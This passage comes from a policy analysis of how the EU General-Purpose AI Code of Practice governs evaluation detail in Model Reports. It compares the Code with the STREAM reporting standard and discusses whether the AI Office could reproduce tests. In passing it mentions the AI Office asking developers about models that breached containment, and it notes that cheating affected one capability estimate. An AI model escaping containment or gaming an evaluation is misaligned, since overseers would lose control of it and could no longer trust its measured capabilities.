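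The Code contains even less about disagreement among staff. Measure 7.2(3) requires a description of how the signatory decided to proceed, including whether and how input from independent external evaluators informed the decision. It does not require the signatory to report whether its own experts objected. Suppose three of the five people on a safety committee voted for release and two thought the model had reached a higher tier. The signatory could accurately write that "the committee reviewed the evidence and approved the release" without mentioning the two who disagreed.

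Other measures make it more likely that such objections will come to light. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include allowing staff to challenge decisions about systemic risk and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and give that information to the AI Office on request. In the example of the divided committee, AI Office staff could ask who took part in the decision and what reasons each side gave, but they would have to think to ask.

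## How much of the detail is left to the developer?

Signatories have a lot of freedom over how much they tell the AI Office about each evaluation. Measure 7.3 requires "descriptions" of the tests, the scoring and the elicitation, but the Code doesn't specify how long or precise these must be. The chapter uses stronger and weaker terms elsewhere, and lawyers on either side could argue from the difference.

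### "High-level", "detailed" and neither

| Subject | In the Model Report | On request, under Measure 10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture | "High-level description" (7.1) | "Detailed description" |
| Evaluations | "Descriptions" (7.3) | "Detailed description" |
| Safety measures | "Description" (7.3) | "Detailed description" |
| Why the risk is acceptable | "Detailed justification" (7.2) | Records of key decisions |

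A developer's lawyer could argue that the drafters wrote "detailed" where they wanted detail. They used the word for the justification in Measure 7.2 and the evaluation file in Measure 10.1, but not for the description of evaluations in Measure 7.3. If that description already had to be detailed, the separate file would seem to add little. On this reading, a developer can send a summary and keep the rest until the AI Office asks for it.

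A lawyer for the AI Office could answer that the drafters also wrote "high-level" when an outline was enough, as they did in Measure 7.3 itself for the developer's plans for the next six months. They left the term out for evaluations, which suggests that an outline of a test is not enough. The separate file would still have a purpose even if Measure 7.3 required a lot of detail, because the file covers every evaluation under the chapter, including lighter tests whose results may not be relevant enough for the Model Report.

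The natural reading is that developers must report more than an outline but less than the full file, which still leaves a wide range. The requirements for serious incidents are more specific. Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a signatory must report, from the start and end dates to a root cause analysis, whereas point (e) covers evaluations in only five short phrases.

The "detailed justification" required by Measure 7.2 may in practice leave developers less choice about how much detail to report. A signatory that relies on a test score to show that a risk is acceptable can hardly give such a justification without explaining how it obtained the score.

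### Other provisions that affect the level of detail

| Provision | What the signatory may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.3(1)(e) | Omit results that don't help readers to understand the risks, and omit human baselines that aren't "applicable" | It must include relevant results, even unfavourable ones |
| Recital (c) | Give less detail when the risk is lower | It should give more when the risk is higher |
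| Commitment 7, on small and mid-sized firms | Give less detail throughout | Only as far as its size and capacity make this necessary |
| Commitment 7, on other reports | Refer to information instead of repeating it | The AI Office must already have the information |
| Commitment 7, on several models | Write one report for all of them | Readers could not understand the risk process for one model without the others |
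| Measure 1.2, on earlier assessments | Reuse parts of them | They must still be appropriate |
| Measure 1.2, on lighter tests | Run them below the Appendix 3 standards | The full assessment before release must still meet those standards |

Recital (c) seems sensible, since a model that poses little risk doesn't need a long report, but the signatory is the one who estimates the risk. Suppose a signatory tests a model with weak scaffolding, concludes that the cyber risk is low and writes half a page about it. If the conclusion is wrong, the half page is unlikely to reveal the mistake. It would be safer to base the level of detail on how much harm could follow if the estimate were wrong.

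The allowance for small and mid-sized firms depends on the company's size, not on how dangerous the model is, and it applies only "to the extent necessary". A firm with four evaluators might not have time to write up every test at length, but it would struggle to show that it needed to leave out the number of tasks and attempts.

Few small firms are likely to need the allowance now. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they drafted the text for only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't adjust the threshold, or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models, more small firms could submit shorter reports.

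Referring to earlier reports saves work but can mislead if the test has changed. A signatory might write that it elicited its new model "as described in our previous Model Report", even though the new model has tools the old one lacked. A joint report creates a similar problem, because readers need to know which model produced each score.

Readers also need to know which results come from lighter tests, but the Code doesn't expressly require signatories to label them.

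### Limits on the developer's freedom

Four features of the text discourage very thin reports: the duty to provide "all results" relevant to the risks, the fact that the list in point (e) is a minimum, the rule on redactions, and the way signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter.

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it, so it cannot black out a passage to protect a trade secret. But the rule covers only what the signatory has written down, so leaving out the number of attempts does not count as redaction.

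Under recital (i), signatories interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Objective B of the chapter is to enable the AI Office to assess compliance. A description that gives AI Office staff no way to assess the evaluation serves neither aim. Recitals usually guide interpretation without creating duties, so the AI Office would have a stronger case against such a description if it also relied on the duty in Measure 7.3(1) to give "any information relevant to understanding" the results.

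### What guidance has the AI Office given?

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators (numerical measures of compliance). The chairs explained that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told stakeholders not to expect indicators in the final text. The Code therefore depends heavily on what developers write in their reports.

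By late November 2026, the AI Office did not appear to have published a template for the Model Report. METR (2025) released an unofficial example of a Safety and Security Framework based on the Code. The example includes a section on what a Model Report should contain. Developers may copy it freely, but it doesn't bind them or the AI Office.

Official guidance has mostly dealt with how developers should test their models and who should do the testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that assessing advanced models requires great expertise and enough time. She said the Commission had therefore sent about ten developers guidelines on external evaluation along with its requests for safety information, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Such guidelines can indirectly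 affect the Model Report. For example, if they recommend a minimum testing period, a signatory would be wise to state how long its own tests took.

Signatories may also receive advice in private. The European Commission reports that the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025 to improve how they assess and mitigate risks. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Office prefers to try these dialogues before using its formal powers. Developers may therefore know much more than the public about how much detail the AI Office expects, though advice to one company doesn't automatically reach the others.

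Signatories could agree on a common approach in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the Taskforce is meant to help signatories apply the Code coherently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The Taskforce could use later meetings to agree on what an evaluation entry should contain.

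The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, could also help. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November 2026 the panel's members were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations. They had already contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked the companies about all instances in which their models had breached containment, which shows that it can ask for specific facts when it knows what it is looking for.

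Signatories risked little by submitting a report with few details during the Code's first year. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the Commission's promise that, until 2 August 2026, it would consider signatories to be acting in good faith even if they had not fully implemented the Code. That period is over, but the AI Office does not appear to have stated publicly which reports it would reject.

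It can do so without rewriting the Code. The European Commission plans to review the text at least every two years, and the AI Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts between reviews. Guidance would also spare the Commission from having to invite signatories to sign again, as it would for new text.

### A thin entry and a full entry

The fictional test of 40 cyber tasks shows how much the level of detail can vary. Suppose the developer's next systemic risk tier starts at a score of 35%. It could describe the test like this:

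> The evaluation team tested the model on an internal set of tasks that required finding and exploiting security flaws. The model worked as an agent with standard security tools, and the team used state-of-the-art elicitation. Software scored the attempts, and the model succeeded in 30% of them. It performed worse than human experts but better than the previous model. Its scores varied somewhat across settings.

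A fuller entry for the same evaluation might read:

> In each of the 40 tasks, the model must break into a server on a separate simulated network and retrieve a hidden code. Software counts an attempt as a success if the code is correct. The model had 10 attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The team tested a version without refusal training and gave it a command line, common security tools and a file for notes. They improved the prompts over four rounds on separate practice tasks, and the last round added one percentage point. The model succeeded in 120 of 400 attempts (30%). It solved 6 tasks every time, 12 sometimes and 22 never, and an annex gives the number of successes on each task. For new tasks of the same kind, the 95% confidence interval is 18% to 42%. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the model succeeded in 148 of 400 attempts (37%). With the 2.5 million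 token limit, the release version with safeguards succeeded in 12 of 400 (3%), and the previous model without safeguards in 76 of 400 (19%). Six security professionals divided 20 of the tasks among themselves, with one attempt per task and a limit of eight hours. They solved 13 (65%), while the model's success rate on the same tasks was 34%. Staff read the trajectories of all 120 successes and 80 of the failures in the main test. They found no shortcuts, and re-ran three attempts in which the software had crashed.

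Everything in the thin entry is true. The table compares both entries with the wording of Measure 7.3(1)(e).

| Wording | Thin entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| "All results" | Falls short, because it omits the 37%, 19% and 3% scores and the human score | Gives every overall score, plus counts for each task in the main test |
| (i) How the signatory conducted the evaluation | Arguably enough, but gives no number of attempts or token limit | Gives both |
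| (ii) Tests and tasks | Arguably enough, but gives only the subject | Gives the number of tasks and the goal |
| (iii) Scoring | Doubtful, because it doesn't explain what counted as a success | Gives the rule and the checks |
| (iv) Elicitation | Falls short, because it claims to meet the standard without describing any method | Describes the version, tools and prompt work |
| (v) Comparisons | Arguably enough, because it makes all three comparisons in words | Makes all three with numbers |

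The thin entry probably fails two of the six rows and could pass most of the others. The developer could fix the elicitation row by adding "with prompt engineering and scaffolding", but that would tell the reader little more.

The omission under "all results" matters most. A reader of the thin entry would think the model was below the 35% tier, but the full entry shows that it reached 37% with more tokens.

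The developer must report the 37% score only because it ran the test with the higher token limit. If it had stopped at 2.5 million tokens, the AI Office could still argue that the elicitation fell short of Appendix 3.2, but staff would need to know the token limit to see the problem, and the thin entry doesn't give it.

Some of the most useful facts in the full entry are covered only by the general duty to give relevant information, such as the confidence interval, the gain from the last round of prompt work and the number of trajectories that staff read. A reader of the thin entry could find some of the prompts and tools in the five random samples, but not the missing scores.

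### Arguments for leaving the detail to developers

Testing methods change quickly, so a fixed form could soon be out of date. Developers who signed the chapter subscribed to recital (f), in which Samwald and colleagues called finding the most effective methods "an evolving challenge" and encouraged recognition of alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A form from July 2025 might have had a box for the success rate but none for how testers treat cheating, which made a large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol a year later.

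*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that the AI Office can standardise how developers document their results without standardising how they test. It accepts that different methods can reveal risks that a single framework would miss. For the documentation, it proposes a shared template that covers the model version, the evaluators' credentials and access, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the hazards tested and the known limitations.

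This is a good answer for most kinds of test. The number of attempts matters whether a model is answering exam questions or attacking a network. Open-ended testing often produces no score, so it would fit a template less well, but a free-text section could cover it. The chairs and vice-chairs did not expect the Code to be enough by itself either. They wrote that drafting it had required "difficult trade-offs", and they wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology developed.

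Developers can also argue that some details, such as model trajectories from weapons tests, are dangerous, and that each extra copy increases the risk of theft. Recital (e) calls for proportionate protection of sensitive information when companies share it.

The danger is a strong reason not to publish such material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from the AI Office, which receives Model Reports in confidence and can specify a secure channel. Most of what the thin entry omits isn't dangerous. For the few trajectories that are, the signatory and the AI Office could agree on stricter handling.

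Another argument is that writing reports takes evaluators' time away from testing, which matters most in small teams. Long reports also take time to read, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small. A developer that sends 2,000 pages could satisfy every point of Measure 7.3 and still make the important result hard to find.

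But a thin report doesn't necessarily save much work. The developer in the example would already have nearly all the facts in the full entry, because its staff needed them to run and score the test. If the AI Office has to ask for them later, both sides spend more time on letters and meetings. Christoph adds that without a common format, a developer may have to prepare separate packages for different countries. A one-page summary with a standard structure, followed by annexes, would probably save writers and readers time.

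### Arguments against it

Critics worry that developers will choose what to test and report. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. That finding predates the Code, which now requires every signatory to assess four specified risks and report all relevant results. These duties make it much harder to ignore a whole category of risk, but they do less to prevent selective reporting within a category, where a developer can choose which settings to try and how precisely to describe them.

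CSET sees predefined risk tiers as a further safeguard, because a developer can't adjust its risk tolerance just before a release. The safeguard is weaker than CSET suggests, since signatories may update their tiers. It also works only if the developer reports scores precisely enough for AI Office staff to compare them with the tier.

A second concern is that readers won't be able to compare results. Christoph warns that if the AI Office accepts free-form reports, regulators elsewhere will each create their own template. If reports used a common summary format, an official in Tokyo or Canberra could judge whether an evaluation was good enough without commissioning a new one.

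Even with a common summary template, some scores would not be comparable. If one developer reports 30% on its own 40 tasks and another reports 30% on a different set, the second set may be far harder. Setups will also differ, because developers have to adapt them to each model. But the template would show readers why two scores differ or can't be compared, which they can't learn from two entries with little detail.

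The broadest objection is that companies have too much influence over how their own products are judged. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch civil-society organisation, argues that the Code leaves risk identification, thresholds and the timing of assessments largely to developers. ALLAI took part in the drafting and criticises its final stages, when developers attended several closed-door workshops. ALLAI also believes that Model Reports largely formalise what companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

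Developers could reply that they know their models best and are well placed to choose the tests. CSET disagrees with part of ALLAI's criticism and says the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But ALLAI also welcomes the final text's clearer demands for rigorous evaluation.

ALLAI's main concern is who decides that a risk is acceptable. A more detailed report would leave that decision with the developer but make it easier to challenge. With the thin entry, AI Office staff could only ask general questions about a score of 30%, while the full entry would let them ask why the developer had released a model that scored 37% when its own tier started at 35%.

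## Is the required detail enough for AI Office staff to judge an evaluation?

Judging an evaluation means deciding, from the documents alone, whether it supports the developer's conclusion. Measure 7.3 requires enough detail for AI Office staff to judge some parts of an evaluation but not others. They can expect a description of how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, but they may not learn how reliable the scoring was or what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

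Staff need to answer four questions:

- Is the test relevant to the risk?
- Was the test sound, with enough tasks and accurate scoring?
- Did the testers push the model hard enough?
- Does the conclusion follow from the result?

The Code has no checklist for answering them, but researchers outside the AI Office have written one that can serve as a yardstick.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria that a published report should meet. Its eight authors work at evaluation and policy groups such as METR and GovAI, at Stanford University, or independently.

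The three lead authors each separately expanded an older checklist for CBRN tests. The team merged the drafts, then revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They dropped items that would give readers little information, and tried to avoid requiring much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. Five people also used a near-final version to score two real reports, to check that different readers would give similar scores.

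Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and a fuller version, which earns a whole point.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | One question with a sample answer | Whether the example is typical of the test |
| Elicitation | A list of methods, including prompts, tools and scaffolding | Close detail on each method, limits on tokens or time, and sampling settings |
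| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Human baseline | The number of people and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. Version 1 of their criteria was still the latest in October 2025, when three of the authors used it to grade published reports.

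### How the Code compares

The table below compares the subject of each STREAM criterion with the text that Samwald and colleagues drafted. "Required" means Measure 7.3 covers the subject, though perhaps in less detail than STREAM. "Implied" means Measure 7.3 doesn't list it, but a signatory would need it to show internal validity, external validity or reproducibility, as Appendix 3.1 requires. "Not asked for" means neither applies. Points (d) to (g) are from Measure 7.3(1).

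| Question | Subject of the STREAM criterion | In the Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The capability tested and the threat it relates to | Implied | External validity |
| Relevance | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability | Not asked for | Measure 7.2 covers part of this |
| Relevance | An example question and answer | Required | Point (f) |
| Soundness | Number of questions or tasks | Implied | Internal validity |
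| Soundness | Answer format and scoring method | Required | Point (e)(ii) and (iii) |
| Soundness | Origin and checking of the answer key | Implied | Internal validity |
| Soundness | Human graders: who they were | Implied | Internal validity |
| Soundness | Human graders: how they worked | Required | Point (e)(iii) |
| Soundness | Human graders: how often they agreed | Implied | Internal validity |
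| Soundness | AI grader: which model | Implied | Reproducibility |
| Soundness | AI grader: how it worked | Required | Point (e)(iii) |
| Soundness | AI grader: checks against other graders | Implied | Internal validity |
| Soundness | Main scores | Required | "All results" in point (e) |
| Soundness | Uncertainty and number of runs | Implied | Internal validity |
| Elicitation | Model version | Required | Point (e)(v) |
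| Elicitation | Active safeguards and attempts to bypass them | Required | Points (d)(ii) and (e)(iv) |
| Elicitation | Elicitation methods | Required | Point (e)(iv) |
| Elicitation | Results under other test conditions | Required | Point (e)(v) |
| Conclusion | Human baseline: who took part | Not asked for | None |
| Conclusion | Human baseline: scores | Required | Point (e)(v), "where applicable" |
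| Conclusion | Human baseline: time, tools and incentives | Not asked for | None |
| Conclusion | Reason for having no human baseline | Not asked for | None |
| Conclusion | Another reference point if there is no human baseline | Not asked for | Point (e)(v) covers only other versions and settings |
| Conclusion | Conclusion about risk, linked to the evidence | Required | Point (d), and Measure 7.2 |
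| Conclusion | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | Not asked for | Measure 7.2 covers part of this |
| Conclusion | Expected performance in the near future | Required | Measure 7.3(4), in outline |
| Conclusion | Time to consider the results before release | Not asked for | Point (g) covers only the evaluators' time |
| Conclusion | Disagreements about the results | Not asked for | None |

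The totals differ sharply between the four questions.

| Question | Required | Implied | Not asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soundness | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Elicitation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conclusion | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 8 |

No single test needs all 28 items. Twenty apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. Measure 7.3 requires ten of these, the rigour duty implies another four, and the Code doesn't require the other six.

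Several of the marks are debatable. For example, the number of tasks arguably falls under the description of the tests, and a generous reading of the rigour duty might include human baselines. The general duty to give relevant information could even cover every row. But a signatory that supplies information on only the 12 listed subjects would fall well short of STREAM. Even where a row is marked "required", the detail provided may only meet STREAM's minimum.

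### Which gaps could change the verdict?

**The choice of test format can hide progress.** OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's designers recommend a harder format, in which the model must select every correct answer. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The easier format may have hidden o3's improvement over o1.

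OpenAI stated the format, which is probably all that point (e)(iii) would require, and the test's designers published their recommendation after OpenAI's report came out. But an official who didn't know the test could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. To earn full credit under STREAM, a developer would now have to point out such a departure from the designers' recommendation and justify it.

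**Refusals can make a capable model look weak.** SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, so it corrects for refusals before comparing scores. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and correctly answers 36 of the other 40. Its score is 36% if refusals count as wrong answers and 90% if the testers leave them out. Measure 7.3 requires a description of the scoring, but it doesn't specifically require the number of refusals. Without that number, AI Office staff can't tell how far the 36% understates the model's knowledge.

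**An unreliable AI grader can make a model score below a tier it actually reaches.** Suppose a model answers 44% of questions correctly, but the AI grader rejects a fifth of the correct answers. If the grader makes no other mistakes, the reported score is about 35%. If the tier starts at 40%, the signatory would wrongly conclude that the model falls below it. Under STREAM, the developer must state whether it checked the grader against human experts or another AI grader, and for full credit it must report how often they agreed.

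Changing the grader also makes scores harder to compare over time. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier system cards, because graders, datasets and other details change. AI Office staff comparing two Model Reports could mistake a change of grader for a change in the model. To avoid this, a signatory can score the old model again with the new grader and report both results.

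**Without a human baseline, a high score may look unremarkable.** Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, the model looks much more capable beside the expert scores than it did in the original chart.

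The Code would probably have required Google to include these scores, since published baselines existed and were clearly relevant. But a signatory that considers a baseline inapplicable doesn't have to explain why. If it does report a baseline, it doesn't have to describe the people tested or the conditions. In the fictional cyber test, security professionals solved 65% of their tasks with eight hours for each, while the model solved 34%. If the professionals had been given one hour per task and solved only 25%, the developer could have used that equally accurate figure to report that its model outperformed experts, which would support a different conclusion about the risk.

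**Officials can't tell from a score alone how much weight to give it.** In one of STREAM's fictional examples, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer treats a model score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill. An official who didn't know how easy the test is might treat 55% and 65% as nearly the same result, although only the lower score helps to rule out the risk.

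STREAM also requires the developer to say which results would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it recorded those criteria in advance. In another example, a developer would have assigned a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions were met. The conditions include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

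Measure 7.2(2) comes close to this, because it requires the signatory to state when its justification would no longer hold. But the signatory could meet this requirement by naming only future events, such as better scaffolding, without saying which test results would have stopped the release. Staff would then find it hard to tell whether the developer had been prepared to accept an unfavourable result.

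### The limits of the yardstick

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for one method and one area of risk. They think it would be relatively easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity, but they don't consider it sufficient for red-teaming or human uplift studies.

The advice for uplift studies is only provisional. Developers should explain how they chose the task and point out limitations, such as a short timescale or the use of harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. The advice also includes borrowing from established standards such as CONSORT, which covers reports of clinical trials. AI Office staff who read a trial of novices in a laboratory would therefore need more than the 28 criteria to judge it.

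STREAM also measures only the reporting, so a developer that clearly describes a poor test could score higher than one that writes little about a sound test.

STREAM is meant for public documents, so it lets developers withhold hazardous details if they share them with an independent third party that vouches for them. The AI Office can receive those details directly. A heavily redacted example question might satisfy STREAM, but it would be a poor substitute for the samples the Office is entitled to see.

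The Code is stricter than STREAM in some ways. Under STREAM, a developer needs to publish only one example and can choose it, while the Code requires five random samples. The Code also requires information about the testers' access and any available external reports. But STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, while the Code lets signatories refer to reports that the AI Office already has.

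*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting evaluations in a short summary that lists each benchmark with its score, metric and prompting method. Its card for OLMo 2, a small open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 but no metric, because Dhar and colleagues could not find one in the model's documentation. A summary like this makes missing information easy to spot, but it doesn't contain enough detail to judge a test.

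IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* covers the risks of developers using a model inside the company, often before release. Its format is meant to satisfy the Code as well as laws in California and New York.

### What published reports leave out

Outsiders can't grade the confidential Model Reports, but several studies have graded what developers publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then settled disagreements with the help of a third. They also invited the companies to comment.

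| Report | Best-reported test: criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

In the overall comparison, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report, so the companies could improve their reports considerably by copying one another. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusions. Measure 7.3 now requires sample questions and a description of elicitation, so the AI Office should be receiving material that these companies did not publish.

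The sample is small, and the authors chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time. All three authors had helped to write STREAM. The reports came out before both STREAM and the final Code, and the authors' impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers and found wider differences. It rated Anthropic's reporting on biological and chemical tests as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed. It found no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek is the only one of the three that is not a signatory, so the gap between it and the other two is little evidence of how much the reports that reach the AI Office differ.

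A much larger study looked at benchmark results of all kinds. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They used software to check whether each result came with basic information, such as the prompt template and the limit on output length. They found that:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the details needed to reproduce the result;
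- the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for;
- only one organisation had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark;
- where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

If two organisations get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, a reader needs the missing details about how each ran the test to tell which score to rely on. Reuel and colleagues also found that, where developers and outsiders had both reported results, the developers' reports contained none of the reproducibility details, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

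These figures can't be applied directly to Model Reports. Most of the benchmarks have nothing to do with systemic risk, and the software could count only information in the databases it searched.

The AI Office probably receives more detail than public documents contain. Developers leave sensitive details out of those documents, and some already share more with government testing institutes than they publish. But if a developer published no confidence interval because it never calculated one, its Model Report could well lack one too.

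### Who will judge the reports?

Even a full report is of little use if nobody has the time or knowledge to check it. Using STREAM to score how a report describes one multiple-choice test with a human baseline takes 15 judgments, plus five for the report as a whole. A Model Report with 30 such tests would need 30 × 15 + 5 = 455 judgments, or 910 if two people scored it independently. At three minutes per judgment, the two people would need about 45 hours in total, and they would have checked only whether the information was there.

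That is manageable for one report, but harder for a small unit that also has to read regular updates. Staff could save time by first checking which tests the signatory's case for release depends on. If a signatory relies on a low virology score to rule out a risk, for example, that test deserves a close reading, while a general science exam in the same report may not.

Judging the tests also takes several kinds of expertise. A statistician can see that ten attempts are too few but may not know whether a question about growing viruses is hard, while a virologist may recognise an easy question but miss a fault in the scaffolding. The number of staff therefore matters less than whether the unit can call on the right specialist for each risk.

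The scientific panel could fill some of these gaps. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, its members advise the AI Office and help develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models. They must keep the information they obtain confidential, so a panel member with the right background could in principle advise on a hazardous test without making it public.

Once the panel has settled the scope of its work on evaluations, it could be especially useful in judging whether conclusions follow from results, where the Code requires the least detail. Its members could advise on what score on a common biology test would be worrying, or which human experts make a fair comparison. Staff could then judge every signatory against the same reference points instead of the ones each developer chose.

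## Could the AI Office repeat an evaluation?

The AI Office could repeat some of a signatory's evaluations, but not from the Model Report alone. Staff would need each test's tasks, its software and the right version of the model. Measure 7.3 doesn't list any of these among the report's contents, and some of the material may no longer exist.

Repeating a test can reveal errors that reading a report cannot. For example, a bug in the grading software could make the score wrong, even if the signatory describes its test clearly and draws a conclusion that follows from the score.

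### How the Code defines reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be reproducible. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues defined this as the ability to obtain consistent results with "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". Other researchers and engineers should then be able to validate the results, reproduce them or improve on them. The glossary gives three examples of how a signatory may show reproducibility:

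- successful peer review, or successful reproduction by independent third parties;
- secure release to the AI Office of "adequate amounts" of evaluation data and code, with documentation of the methods, the test environment, the computing environment and the elicitation techniques;
- use of publicly available technical standards, tools and APIs (interfaces through which outside software can send prompts to a model).

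Secure release would give the AI Office most of what it needs. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the signatory would hand over the test environment itself or only documents about it. This hardly matters for a set of exam questions, but engineers could need weeks to rebuild a simulated corporate network from a description.

A signatory can also choose one of the other examples and send the AI Office no code. Peer reviewers usually read a description of a method without running it. A test on a public API is easy to repeat while the model is available, but many tests for dangerous abilities, including some of the most important, use a helpful-only version of the model, which developers don't normally offer to the public.

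Measure 7.3 doesn't expressly require a signatory to state which route it took. AI Office staff could argue that the route is "information relevant to understanding" the results, or ask for it under Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep evidence that they have followed the chapter.

### Three ways to check a result

AI Office staff could check a result by rescoring the old outputs, rerunning the test or designing a new one. Only rerunning the test matches the glossary's definition of reproducibility.

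| Check | What it shows | Materials needed | Provisions that could supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-score stored outputs | Whether the developer marked the model's work correctly | The outputs, the answer key or scoring rules, and any grading software | Measure 7.3(1)(f) for samples of outputs; Article 91 for the rest |
| Re-run the same test on the same model version | Whether the same setup gives a consistent result | The tasks, code, scaffolding, prompts, settings and test environment, and the exact model version | Secure release, if the signatory chooses it; Measure 10.1 and Annex XI for descriptions; Article 91 for further information; Article 92 for the model |
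| Test the same claim with a new test | Whether the conclusion holds beyond the developer's own tasks | New tasks, access to the model, and an account of how the developer elicited it | Measure 7.3(1)(e)(iv) for the elicitation; Article 92 for the model |

Re-scoring is the check that takes the least work, and it doesn't require the model. In the earlier example of an AI grader that cut a score of 44% to about 35%, roughly 9% of all outputs had the wrong mark. If staff accurately re-scored 100 random outputs, they would expect to find about nine errors and would almost certainly find at least one. Re-scoring would not show that the testers had used weak scaffolding, because the outputs would all come from the same weak setup.

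AI Office staff who re-run a test need to know how close their score should be to the original. The glossary requires "consistent" results but sets no tolerance. In the full entry for the fictional cyber test, the model solved 6 of the 40 tasks every time, 12 sometimes and 22 never, for a score of 30%. Suppose the model has a 50% chance on each attempt at the 12 tasks it solved sometimes. If staff repeated all 400 attempts, there would be a 95% chance that the two scores differed by less than about 4 percentage points. A second score of 27% or 33% would be consistent with the first, but 37% would suggest that the setup had changed, such as the token limit.

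The counts for each task allow a more sensitive check. If the model now failed several of the 6 tasks that it had always solved, staff would have reason to suspect a fault even if the overall score were still 30%. They could also save money by making one attempt at each task instead of ten. The two scores could then differ by up to about 9 points by chance, so the check could catch a large error but not a small one.

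Results agree much less closely when the test is new. With 40 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, a model that scored 30% on the first set could score anywhere from about 14% to 46% on the second without contradicting the first result. The new test could still change the decision. If the model scored 42% on it, the average across all 80 tasks would be 36%, above the fictional developer's 35% tier. Staff would then have shown that the developer's tasks gave too low an estimate to rely on, though not that the developer made a mistake.

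Some tests are too small for a re-run to reveal much. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By Fisher's exact test at the 5% level, the result of ten more attempts would differ significantly from the first only if the model succeeded nine or ten times, and not even if it failed every time. For a test like this, reading the trajectories may be a better use of staff time than running ten more attempts.

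### Descriptions that the AI Office can request

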